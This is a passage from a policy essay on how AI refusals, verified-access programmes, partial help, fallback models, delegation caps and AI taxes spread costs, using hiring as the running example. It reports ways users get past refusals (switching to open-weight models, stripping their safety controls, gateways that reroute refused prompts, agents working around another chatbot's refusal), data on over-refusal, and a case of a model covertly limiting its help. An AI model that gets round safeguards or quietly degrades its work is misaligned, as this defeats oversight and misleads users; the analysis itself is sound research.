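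American laws on pornography affect a much broader public. Since 2023, many states have required adult sites to check visitors' ages, but not all sites have complied. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to compare states that passed such laws with a weighted mix of states that had not. Three months later, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 percent. Searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1 percent, and searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be elsewhere, had risen by 23.6 percent.

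These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. They also measure searches rather than visits. Lang and colleagues think total use probably fell somewhat, but that people adapted mainly by going to sites that didn't ask their age.

Italian programmers needed to know about location-hiding tools, whereas visitors to adult sites only had to type the name of another site, which the broader public could do. A refused chatbot user is usually closer to the position of the adult-site visitor, because other chatbots are easy to find and, as PowerBench found, some refuse far less than others. But an age check is plainly visible and blocks everyone, while a user who meets a refusal may assume that all chatbots would refuse or that she did something wrong, and this difference could matter a lot.

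### Determined users who don't bother

People may not use a workaround even when *k* is low. The company manager could get his ranking for $1 of his time, but if the request is refused at six in the evening, he might just read the applications himself on the train. If many determined users behave this way, small obstacles would stop a good deal of delegation, and refusals would protect human control better than the cost formula predicts.

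Even on research websites that attract enthusiasts and testers, most refused conversations ended at the refusal, and only a fifth of written follow-ups used pressure or tricks. Kireyev cites older work by Li and colleagues on a banking chatbot, in which a single failure to make progress preceded about 45 percent of long-term departures. In contests to break AI defences, nearly everyone gets past the simple ones, but only a small, skilled group gets past the more complex ones.

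Many employers approve one AI system and forbid the rest, so a manager who sends applicants' details to another chatbot risks a reprimand. His personal *k* may therefore be much higher than his company's. The refusal stops him until the company signs a contract with a second provider.

How much refusing a request to make a decision protects human control depends on whether a person or software sends the request. Suppose a company's twenty managers each type ten hiring requests a month into a chatbot, and its recruitment software sends another 5,000. If refusals make half of the managers give up, they prevent 100 of the 5,200 delegated decisions, or about 2 percent. The software's requests still get answered, because its engineers change a setting once so that refused requests go to a second model.

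If managers did all the delegating by hand, the same carelessness would prevent half of it. There seem to be no published figures on how hiring requests divide between people and software, though few measurements of workarounds would matter more to the argument. Software can send far more requests than people can type, so its share seems likely to grow, along with the share of delegation that a small obstacle barely affects.

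Carelessness also doesn't help the charity manager. She gives up in either case.

### Whether workarounds are getting cheaper

In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a free download under a licence that allows nearly any use. The model has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost. Users can also modify such a model to remove its safety controls. A free substitute close to the best commercial models would seem to lower *k* for everyone.

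A model that is free to download still costs money to run. Running GLM-5.2 privately takes eight H200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, according to Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Suppose that renting such a machine costs $25 an hour and that an engineer charges $400 for the day it takes to set it up. The charity manager, who needs the machine for an hour, would pay $425 for her one ranking. A company that used it for 100 hours to produce 10,000 rankings would pay $2,900, or 29 cents each.

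The charity manager has easier options. She can use a copy that a company hosts, or a smaller open-weight model that runs on a good laptop. Ranking a dozen applicants doesn't take the best model. For a task like hers, the money part of *k* is probably small. The rest of *k* is finding out that the alternative exists, setting it up, and trusting it with applicants' personal details.

AI agents could reduce that part too. An agent that works on her computer could notice the refusal, open another chatbot, paste in the applications and bring back the ranking. The evidence on refused users predates capable agents, so any claim that ordinary users have such help in practice, or that it gets them past refusals, is an inference from what the tools can do. An agent might also decline to work around another system's refusal, and an employer might forbid the workaround.

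If an agent lowers her *k* from $10 to 50 cents, a refusal costs her less than it costs the company manager, so she is no longer at a disadvantage. But this also removes the protection, as the cheaper chatbot did.

Open-weight substitutes could also become scarcer. In August 2026, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to its next model, GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If other developers do the same, refusals of the most demanding and dangerous requests may again become harder to work around. Refused hiring requests would still have a workaround, because people who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June can keep their copies, and that model reads job applications well enough.

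## Verified access, partial help and weaker substitute models

Some providers can spare refused users from finding their own workarounds by lifting restrictions for people who prove who they are, answering part of a request, or passing it to a weaker model. They developed these measures for dangerous subjects such as hacking and biology, but only partial help looks well suited to refusals that protect human control.

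### What providers ask of verified users

*Verified access* is a programme that relaxes refusals for users who prove their identity and purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious programs and responding to attacks. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences. Specialized Access is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and other critical infrastructure.

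OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, its line of security products. OpenAI offers two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced security testing. At both companies, individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, on the following terms.

| | Anthropic (Defense Access) | OpenAI (Daybreak Blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Paid | Paid |
| Identity | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | Identity check, including government ID |
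| Account security | Multi-factor login, in a stricter form from 15 December 2026 | Physical security key |
| Data | Anthropic retains it | Approval brings no right to zero retention |
| Target for a decision | Two days | None given |
| Still restricted | Developing attacks and attack tools | The newest models keep their standard safeguards |

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks government ID. Anthropic accepts only original, physical identity documents, and it does not accept digital driving licences or student cards.

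Anthropic's new two-day target replaces the target of seven business days in an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. Red Team applications have a two-week target, which Anthropic is currently missing because of high demand. Specialized applications have no target because Anthropic reviews each one with the US government.

Approval doesn't remove every block. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in all tiers, and warns that approved users may still be refused help with permitted work. The programme also leaves the biology safeguards in place, and Anthropic runs a separate scheme for those.

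Individuals can no longer get looser safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approved users got looser safeguards on GPT-5.5, then the default model. Now GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse less only for organisations with Red approval, so an independent researcher with Blue approval has to choose between the newest model and one that refuses less.

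### Who can afford to apply

A company with a compliance department already has much of what the higher tiers require. An in-house testing team applying for Red Team Access can show a current security certificate, evidence of its past work, and confirmation that someone authorises each test in advance. It must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client.

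Large organisations can also avoid data retention more easily. Some already have an exemption from Anthropic's rules, which carries over to the programme, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. An individual who has promised a client confidentiality has neither option.

OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access require organisations to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over misuse of their access, and the usual limits on their liability don't apply. A company of five people with no legal department may have to sign without knowing whether this risk is acceptable.

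Verification is affordable for people who need it often, including some who work alone, but expensive for people who need it only occasionally. Suppose a company's compliance officer spends ten hours on the forms at $60 an hour, and its security staff would otherwise meet 1,000 refusals a year. Applying costs the company 60 cents per refusal avoided. A lone developer who spends two hours at the same rate and buys a $50 security key, but would otherwise meet only five refusals a year, pays $34 for each. A freelancer with the same expenses who looks for software flaws all year and would otherwise meet 500 refusals pays 34 cents.

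One developer's experience fits the occasional case. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, November 2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. Claude Code found one with a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. He objected to waiting several days for an exemption, handing over his ID and giving up control of his data without a guarantee of approval. Instead, he used open-weight models hosted in the European Union, including GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had limited to selected partners in August. These models confirmed the problem and helped him fix it.

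For him, an exemption was more burdensome than switching, so the programme didn't lower his *k* at all. His post is a single angry account, so we can't infer from it how many developers did the same or how many left the problem unfixed.

An application can also fail for no visible reason. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that OpenAI rejected their individual application even though they had passed the ID check, while Anthropic's programme accepted them at once. OpenAI's support staff told the researcher they couldn't escalate the case, and OpenAI confirms that support staff can't override a verification decision. OpenAI has also admitted that a technical error in its verification process caused some individual Blue users to lose access, and it asked them to apply again.

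In its August 2026 article, Cisco Talos calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". It argues that this penalty was worth accepting when the leading commercial models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have now nearly caught up in reasoning, while the commercial models' safeguards have become stricter.

Cisco Talos's remedies mostly suit large teams. A company can run its own model, but it may wait months for the chips and need specialists it doesn't have. It can also rent capacity for a model of its choice, or install a gateway that detects refusals and sends those prompts to a less restricted model. The clinic's technician would gain more from a model that a whole industry pays for and governs together, but Cisco Talos considers this its most speculative suggestion. In the article, Cisco Talos doesn't estimate how many hours defenders lose, and advises security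 teams to start by measuring their own refusal rates.

Without verification, a restriction can also burden people it doesn't target. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

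### Why good credentials don't make delegation safe

Verifying credentials makes sense in security work because the same request is much safer from a hospital's security engineer than from a criminal. But confirming that the charity manager runs a charity doesn't help the provider assess her hiring request, because nobody suspected her of lying and her request adds to the total amount of delegation whoever she is.

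Exempting verified employers could defeat the purpose of the rule. Suppose 100 large employers fill 2,000 posts each and 10,000 small ones fill three each. The large employers account for 200,000 of the 230,000 posts, or 87 percent. If the rule exempts all of them and none of the small ones, it can prevent at most 13 percent of delegated hiring, and small employers bear the whole burden.

A provider could instead exempt people based on how they will use the help, for example employers who promise that a committee will make the final hiring decision. That condition at least concerns human control, but a photo ID can't prove that an employer meets it. The provider would have to inspect how each employer hires people, because a committee could simply approve the model's choice.

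When someone asks an AI to help with a power grab, credentials can count against them. A plan to postpone an election indefinitely is more dangerous if a verified minister has it than if a novelist does. Anthropic already treats some credentials with caution. The earlier October version of its page said the company was more careful with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because such organisations are more likely to pass on or repurpose the models' capabilities.

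These programmes could help against gradual disempowerment because they require a provider to know which accounts belong to the same organisation. Anthropic needs this information to enforce its limits of 75 users per organisation with Red Team Access and 25 with Specialized Access, and it suspends the whole organisation's access if a limit is exceeded. The same information would let a provider count how many hiring decisions an employer delegates, which it can't learn from any single chat. However, the provider would then be enforcing a cap on delegation, and an employer could still spread its requests over several providers.

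### Answering part of the request

A model can also give the user the safe part of what she asked for. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 query-response pairs to compare ways of refusing. Participants preferred *partial compliance*, in which the model gives general information without actionable detail. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's reason for asking barely affected these ratings.

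Zheng and colleagues also found that nine leading models rarely used partial compliance on their own. Training may partly explain this. Six reward models, which are programs that score answers to help train a model, scored partial compliance lower than people did.

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt, also show that users dislike refusals. Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025). Refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for normal answers. Normal answers won less than half the time partly because users can declare a tie. Refusals did better when the prompt was highly sensitive, or when the model explained the refusal in detail and addressed the particular request.

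These votes measure which answers people prefer, not what they lose when a model refuses. A voter who sees a refusal usually has another model's answer beside it, whereas the charity manager has only the refusal. The participants in the other study rated responses but didn't have to use them to finish a task. People may like a friendly, general answer that leaves them with as much work as before.

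OpenAI has built a version of partial help into its training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper by its researchers, describes a training method based on whether the model's answer is safe, rather than on a guess about whether the user means harm. The method penalizes unsafe answers according to how serious the problem is and rewards safe answers for being helpful. A refusal can earn some of that reward by offering a safe alternative.

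OpenAI used this training method in GPT-5. In comparisons of production models and in controlled experiments, it made answers substantially more helpful and also safer, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The remaining mistakes were less severe. OpenAI tested its own method and looked at harm that an answer could do by itself, so the results are only indirect evidence about delegation.

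Partial help changes the cost formula in a way that favours ordinary users. If the partial answer is worth *p*, the user has lost only *v* − *p*, and the refusal costs her

min(*v* − *p*, *k*).

Suppose the model declines to rank the charity's applicants but summarises their applications, which is worth $2.50 to the charity manager. Her loss falls from $4 to $1.50. The company manager's summaries are worth $30 of his $50, but he still sends the request to his second provider because he can get the missing $20 of help for $1, so partial help saves him nothing.

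Partial help can also make a workaround less attractive. If a cheaper chatbot lowered the charity manager's *k* to $3, she would work around a flat refusal of a request worth $4 to her. But if she already has the summaries, she won't spend $3 for another $1.50 of help, so she makes the choice herself. Partial help then preserves some of the protection that the cheaper chatbot would have removed. The company manager would stop at the partial answer only if it gave him nearly everything he wanted.

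For weapons, the line between safe and unsafe help usually depends on detail. A model can explain how explosives work in general and leave out the recipe. For hiring, a developer would instead need to separate helping people understand the applicants from choosing among them, because even a very detailed summary can leave the decision with people, while naming a single candidate takes it away from them. The model could check two hundred applications against criteria the committee wrote, point out missing qualifications and suggest interview questions, but the committee would still have to argue and vote.

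That line is easy to cross gradually. The manager could ask for a score out of 100 for each applicant and sort the scores in a spreadsheet. If the rule also bars scores, she could ask for each applicant's strengths and weaknesses and count them. Even an accurate summary affects the result if nobody reads the original applications, because it leaves out some of what they contain. Partial help therefore keeps people involved without guaranteeing them much influence.

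The typical response in HumanAgencyBench, a warning followed by a recommendation, would withhold nothing. Partial help would protect people only if developers trained models to omit the recommendation, the part many managers want most.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These included security and science questions, as well as suspected attempts to copy Fable 5 by training another model on its answers. Anthropic told users whenever a switch happened. It said switches occurred in under 5 percent of sessions and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

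The rates have changed since then. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the bypass behind the export controls in over 99 percent of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and *Made with Fable 5.1* report large reductions.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches, with fallbacks in under 5 percent of sessions |
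| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a cybersecurity classifier that flags more harmless requests |
| 7 August | Biology fallbacks fall by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches, with about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

Each of these reductions applies to one subject, so we can't subtract them from the original 5 percent. They mostly help people with everyday questions. A patient asking about her lab results is now switched to the weaker model far less often, while a professional who designs drugs still gets it for much of her work. Anthropic made the September changes after customers complained, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents them as a possible pattern for future releases. Competition may therefore reduce the burden, but perhaps mainly for customers a provider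 fears losing.

A substitute answer is usually much better than none. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 still came first on one general index of model ability when Opus 4.8 answered the requests Fable 5 refused, but its standing dropped significantly on tests that counted refusals as failures. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, while the same model with looser safeguards, available to verified users as Mythos 5.1, scored 60.9 percent. Substitute answers probably account for much of that gap.

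According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the Claude apps switch models automatically, while software developers who use the API have to set up switching themselves. This gives ordinary users one advantage, but after a switch, their conversation stays on the weaker model until they change it back. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

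Some users pay for requests that are refused. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before any answer begins, and for those blocked at that stage for suspected copying or some work on developing advanced AI models. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but an honest biologist pays the same as an attacker. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a blocked request of 50,000 tokens would cost 40 cents at the full rate. If a weaker model then answers, the user pays for that answer as well.

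Of the existing safeguards, the restriction on AI development most resembles refusing individual requests because of their combined effect. One engineer's request for help with training infrastructure has little effect on the pace of AI progress, but a great many such requests could affect it. Anthropic first enforced this restriction on Fable 5 without notifying the person who asked. As Willison describes, the company disclosed in its system card that the model would identify such requests and "limit effectiveness". After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off, apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. It now openly switches flagged requests to an Opus model.

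A developer worried about workarounds may prefer to hide a restriction, because users who don't know they are getting worse answers have no reason to go elsewhere. But those users may also rely on bad work, and a large company that routinely compares several models is more likely to notice than a charity. A provider that secretly weakened its help with hiring would also be deciding how institutions run without the people in them knowing, which conflicts with the aim of protecting human control.

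Even openly switching to a weaker model wouldn't protect much in this case. Switching works for cybersecurity and biology because the weaker model can do less harm. But ranking job applicants doesn't take exceptional ability, so if Fable 5.2 passed the manager's two hundred applications to Opus 5, she would still get a usable ranking a minute later. The applicants might suffer from a few extra mistakes, and the committee still wouldn't meet.

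## How uniform caps and prices spread costs

A cap or a price would let the charity manager have any single ranking she asks for, but would limit how many she gets or charge her for each one. The AI system wouldn't have to judge her request, but somebody would have to count requests, and the method of counting largely determines who loses.

### Three kinds of cap

Suppose that AI systems now choose who fills all 230,000 posts each year in the earlier example, which has 100 large employers with 2,000 posts each and 10,000 small ones with three each. The government wants to cut the number of delegated choices to 46,000, a fifth of the total.

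The law could give every employer the same allowance. If each gets 160 choices, the small employers carry on as before and use 30,000 in total. The large employers bear the entire cost, because they share the other 16,000 and each has to hand 1,840 of its 2,000 choices back to people. Some of them might split into subsidiaries to collect several allowances, so the law would need to define "employer" carefully.

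The government could instead cut everyone's delegation by the same percentage. For hiring, the simplest version would require people to make at least four in five of each employer's hiring decisions. An employer that fills 2,000 posts a year could then delegate 400 of them. One that fills three a year could delegate 0.6 of a post, which the law could turn into three posts every five years. Each employer loses help in proportion to the number of posts it fills. Employers choose which posts to delegate, so a sensible one gives up the help where it is least useful. The charity manager might save her three for the jobs that attract two hundred applications.

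A percentage cut can also start from what each employer delegated in the past. An employer that had always kept its hiring committees would then get no allowance, and the others would have a reason to delegate as much as possible before the count began. Governments set some quotas by historical market share, and BITRE, an Australian government research bureau, gives import and grain-marketing quotas as examples.

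Finally, the government could issue 46,000 permits and let employers trade them. If permits sell for $20, the charity manager, whose ranking is worth $4 to her, gains more by selling a permit than by using it. The company manager pays $20 for a permit to get a ranking worth $50 to him. Both gain from the trade, but he is still $20 worse off than he would be without a cap, and an employer with no permit and no use worth $20 loses the help and gets nothing in return. The first owners of the permits get most of the benefit. An equal share for each employer would give small employers something valuable to sell, while permits based on past use would reward the employers who delegated the most.

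Trading would probably move delegation towards large employers, which can pay more. The total stays at 46,000, so this would harm human control only if a delegated choice at a large employer does more damage than one at a charity. All three caps also need to define a decision made by a person. Otherwise, signing off on the software's choice would count as one.

### What a price costs each user

A user who faces a price keeps the help if it is worth more than the charge and drops it if it isn't. With a charge of *t*, each request therefore costs her

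min(*v*, *t*),

before anyone spends the revenue. The formula for a refusal has the same form, but with each user's own workaround cost *k* in place of *t*, which is why a refusal cost the charity manager $4 and the company manager only $1. A charge of $20 still costs her $4, because she drops the request, but it costs him $20.

Users can evade a price too. If the company could run an untaxed model for an extra $1 per ranking, it would pay only that extra $1, and the government would collect nothing.

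How much people will pay for help depends on their wealth as well as their need. Two managers might each face a long evening with the same pile of applications. One manager's company will pay $50 to spare her the evening, while the other's charity can afford only $4. A $20 charge stops only the charity's request, although both evenings are equally long.

How the government uses the revenue can reverse the result. Suppose the charges raise $60 a year per resident, and the government returns all of it as an equal *rebate* to each resident. A teacher who pays $10 in charges and gives up help worth $15 ends up $35 ahead. A consultant who pays $200 and gives up nothing ends up $140 behind. If the government instead spends the money on something that benefits neither of them, the teacher ends up $25 behind and the consultant $200 behind.

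Rebates go to people, but much delegation happens inside organisations. The charity manager would receive $60 as a resident, while the charity would pay the charges or go without the help. A government that wanted to protect charities would have to compensate them separately. Companies may recover the charge from customers through higher prices or from staff through lower pay, just as a soda tax in Berkeley can fall on landowners who sell no soda.

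### When a ration reaches the needy better than a price

Economists have long argued about whether prices or equal rations are better at getting a scarce good to the people who need it most. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, derived a condition for when each method is better. In his model, a fixed supply is either divided equally or sold at the price that makes demand equal supply. Ideally, each person would get what she would buy if everyone had the same income. Weitzman scores each method by the average squared difference between what people get and this ideal, so a lower score is better.

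For example, there might be enough AI rankings for each manager to get six a month. Half of the managers need seven and half need five. If the rankings are sold, rich managers buy two more than they need and poor managers buy two fewer, because a dollar matters less to the rich.

| Manager | Needs | Gets under an equal ration | Gets under a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, greater need | 7 | 6 | 9 |
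| Rich, lesser need | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Poor, greater need | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Poor, lesser need | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The ration misses everyone's need by one, for a score of 1, and the price misses by two, for a score of 4, so the ration is better. But if half the managers needed nine rankings and half needed three, a ration of six would miss by three and score 9. The price would still miss by two and score 4, so it would be better.

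In general, the price does better when

V(need) > (*B* × *p*)² × V(*λ*).

V is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The price is *p*, *B* measures how strongly demand responds to price, and *λ* is how much an extra dollar matters to each person, scaled so that its average is 1. In the example, *B* × *p* is 4 and *λ* is 0.5 for the rich and 1.5 for the poor, so the right-hand side is 16 × 0.25, or 4. The left-hand side is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second.

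A price therefore suits a society where needs vary widely and incomes are fairly equal, while a ration is better when needs are similar and incomes unequal. The right-hand side, which favors a ration, grows with the square of the price, so doubling the price quadruples it. A government that wanted to cut delegation deeply would need a high price, which strengthens the case for a ration.

Weitzman also gives a version of this test that uses data on purchases. The price does better if differences among people with the same income account for more than half of the total variance in what people buy. A provider that knew its customers' incomes could run the test on their use of AI.

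Some employers fill three posts a year and others fill 2,000, which is a reason not to give them all the same allowance. Requiring humans to handle a share of the hiring avoids much of this problem, because an employer that fills more posts may delegate more of them. People's needs for some other kinds of help are probably more alike. If every tenant facing eviction needs roughly one good letter, differences in wealth matter more than differences in need, and an equal ration would serve poor tenants better than a price.

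The model applies to goods that a society wants to reach the people who need them, such as medical care and legal aid. The eviction letter fits this description better than automated hiring. Weitzman accepts that letting people sell their rations benefits both buyer and seller, but it may also take the good away from those who need it most. He leaves out the revenue from a price, and warns that how it is used may matter more than anything he compares.

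### Evidence from fuel taxes and fuel standards

A required human share limits the proportion of decisions that an employer delegates, but not the number. Similarly, fuel economy standards limit the fuel a car uses per mile but not how far people drive, whereas a fuel tax charges for every gallon. Economists disagree about whether the standards or the tax is harder on poor households.

Levinson (2019), in *Energy Efficiency Standards Are More Regressive Than Energy Taxes*, finds that standards are harder on poorer households than taxes are. (A *regressive* burden takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich.) In his theory, richer households buy more efficient cars but also use more fuel. A tax charges them for that fuel, whereas a standard burdens them little because their cars are already efficient. He finds the same pattern in data on American cars when he compares a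 tax and a standard that raise equivalent revenue.

Zhao and Mattauch (2021) get the opposite result for moderate standards in *When standards have better distributional consequences than carbon taxes*. They point out that richer buyers also want size, weight and power in a car, which make fuel economy more expensive to achieve. The table shows part of the 2009 survey data that Levinson compiled and they reanalysed.

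| Household income | Gallons of fuel a year | Average miles per gallon | Average car weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 251 | 26.96 | 1,411 |
| $40,000–49,999 | 683 | 26.58 | 1,515 |
| $100,000 or more | 995 | 26.57 | 1,569 |
| All households | 735 | 26.60 | 1,528 |

Zhao and Mattauch estimated who would bear the burden under stricter and looser standards. When 59 or 61 percent of cars fail to meet the standard, the three poorest income groups bear a much smaller share of the burden than under a fuel tax. When 63 or 70 percent fail, the burden is spread much as it is under the tax. The richest group's cars get only 0.4 miles per gallon less than the poorest group's, which would explain why a small change in the standard makes such a difference.

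Their result also depends heavily on the assumption that the government doesn't direct much of the tax revenue to poorer households. At $1 a gallon, the tax would cost the average household in the poorest group $251, more than 2.5 percent of its income, and the average household in the richest group $995, less than 1 percent. But if the government divided the revenue equally, each household would receive $735. The average household in the poorest group would then gain $484, and the average household in the richest would lose $260, ignoring any change in how much people drive.

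How a cap on delegation to AI compares with a price depends on who delegates the largest share of their decisions. Charities without personnel departments might delegate nearly all their hiring, while large companies keep interview panels for half of theirs. Requiring humans to make a set share of decisions would then burden the charities more, relative to their size, even though the companies delegate hiring for far more posts. Most of the revenue from a charge per delegated decision would come from the companies.

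### Getting round a cap

Users might evade a cap the same way they evade a refusal, for example by borrowing an account or going to another supplier. China's limits on gaming time let researchers look for signs of this on a very large scale. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for only 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and game companies had to check players' ages and enforce the limit.

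*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed seven billion hours of play by 2.4 billion accounts in the 11 weeks before and after China's playtime limit took effect. An account counted as heavy in any week when it was used for more than four hours a day on six days. On average, the share of heavy accounts rose from 0.77 percent before the limit to 0.88 percent after it. When China tightened the limit in September 2021, to one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays, the share rose again, from 0.44 to 0.59 percent.

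Zendle and colleagues don't think the 2019 limit made people play more. The increase was much smaller than the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful change, and several countries without the rule, including Belgium and Sweden, had larger increases over the same weeks. They suggest that children may have used adults' accounts, hidden their location with a VPN, or moved to games from small companies that didn't enforce the limit. But the number of new accounts didn't rise after the limit, so children don't seem to have evaded it by opening extra ones.

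The study is weak evidence that children evaded the cap, because the data contain no ages. Tencent, a large Chinese game company, reported in 2020 that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of playing time on its games. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in this study, and all of them had obeyed the limit, the rate of heavy play would have fallen from 0.77 to about 0.72 percent. An increase among adults could easily have hidden that drop. The data also come mainly from small companies' games, where children would probably go if large companies turned them away.

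If large companies enforce a limit and small ones don't, the limit mainly affects people who stay with the large companies. The same could happen if a government told AI providers to cap delegated hiring, since an employer could use several providers or one that ignored the rule. A cap on the employer would work better. The employer would have to report how it filled all its posts, whichever system it used, so switching providers wouldn't help it avoid the cap. It could still lie, and an inspector would have little to check if the employer ran an open-weight model on its own machines and kept no records.

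### Proposals to tax AI use

Several American politicians want to tax AI, mainly to raise money for people who lose their jobs to it. Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 6 August, and it went to two committees. The pending bill would tax AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever raises more. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, the rates would start at 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and rise with unemployment.

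The bill's sponsors expect large AI companies to pay the tax. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) adds that a company that used an open-weight model to reduce workforce costs would pay the tax itself. This rule is meant to cover determined users who stop buying from AI companies, but a tax inspector would have to establish why the company was using the model.

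The revenue would fund jobs in building, infrastructure, child care and elder care. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar rejects equal payments to everyone because he thinks Americans want to work. So the people who get the new jobs would gain the most, while a charity manager who keeps her current job might pay slightly more for AI and receive nothing directly.

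She would hardly notice the tax. Even if the AI company passed all of it on, a 40-cent request would cost her about one cent more at the starting rates, which won't stop a $4 request, let alone a $50 one. Tokens are also a poor measure of delegation, since summarising the applications might take about as many as choosing an employee. To discourage delegated hiring, a government would have to charge for the decision itself, as the $20 charge does.

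In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel describe a conflict that a larger token tax would face. The tax probably couldn't both greatly reduce AI use and raise a lot of money. A government that wanted to protect human control would prefer the reduced use, but would then have less money to repay the people who gave up AI help. Gordon and Patel add that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and that its costs can spread through the economy when companies use AI to make other things.

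For that reason, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, recommend taxing consumer chatbots but not AI that companies use in manufacturing or research, so that the tax doesn't build up at each stage of production. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic.) They acknowledge the complaint that consumption taxes are regressive, but respond that governments can tax spending at progressive rates and use benefits to offset any remaining harm to poorer people.

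Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar tax on tokens, partly out of concern about gradual disempowerment. The tax would be a percentage of the user's bill, and sales between businesses would be exempt. They warn that AI companies may pass the cost on to users, which in the worst case would exclude people who can barely afford AI. Because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, they want separate rates by language. Otherwise, a manager writing in a language that needs twice as many tokens would pay twice the tax.

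Exempting business purchases helps a tax raise revenue efficiently, but it would leave untaxed most of the delegation that threatens human control. The company manager's hiring software would be exempt, while the tenant who asked a consumer chatbot for help with her eviction would pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues note that a company can also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model itself, because it then has no bill to tax. They suggest monitoring advanced chips to find such companies, and list this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

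Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, took the opposite approach. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that his campaign said his tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers". This would put the charge where most delegated decisions are probably made, though companies could still pass the cost on to consumers by raising prices.

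Michel (2026), who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that workers would end up paying for taxes on chips, power and data centres. He says these taxes raise the price of everything companies make with AI and reduce investment, which slows the growth of productivity and wages. His argument assumes that new tools will keep making workers more productive, as they have in the past, an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues doubt. He also treats slower adoption of AI purely as a loss, though it is the purpose of the tax for anyone trying to limit delegation.

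Other proposals would raise money while making delegated decisions little or no more expensive. Osmonbekov describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would give Americans shares in the companies. Existing shareholders would bear most of the cost. Since the tax wouldn't depend on how much anyone uses AI afterwards, the company manager would have no reason to delegate less. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models, with the proceeds "redistributed in some way". That would raise the cost of each request so little that the tax's effect on people would depend almost entirely on who received the money.

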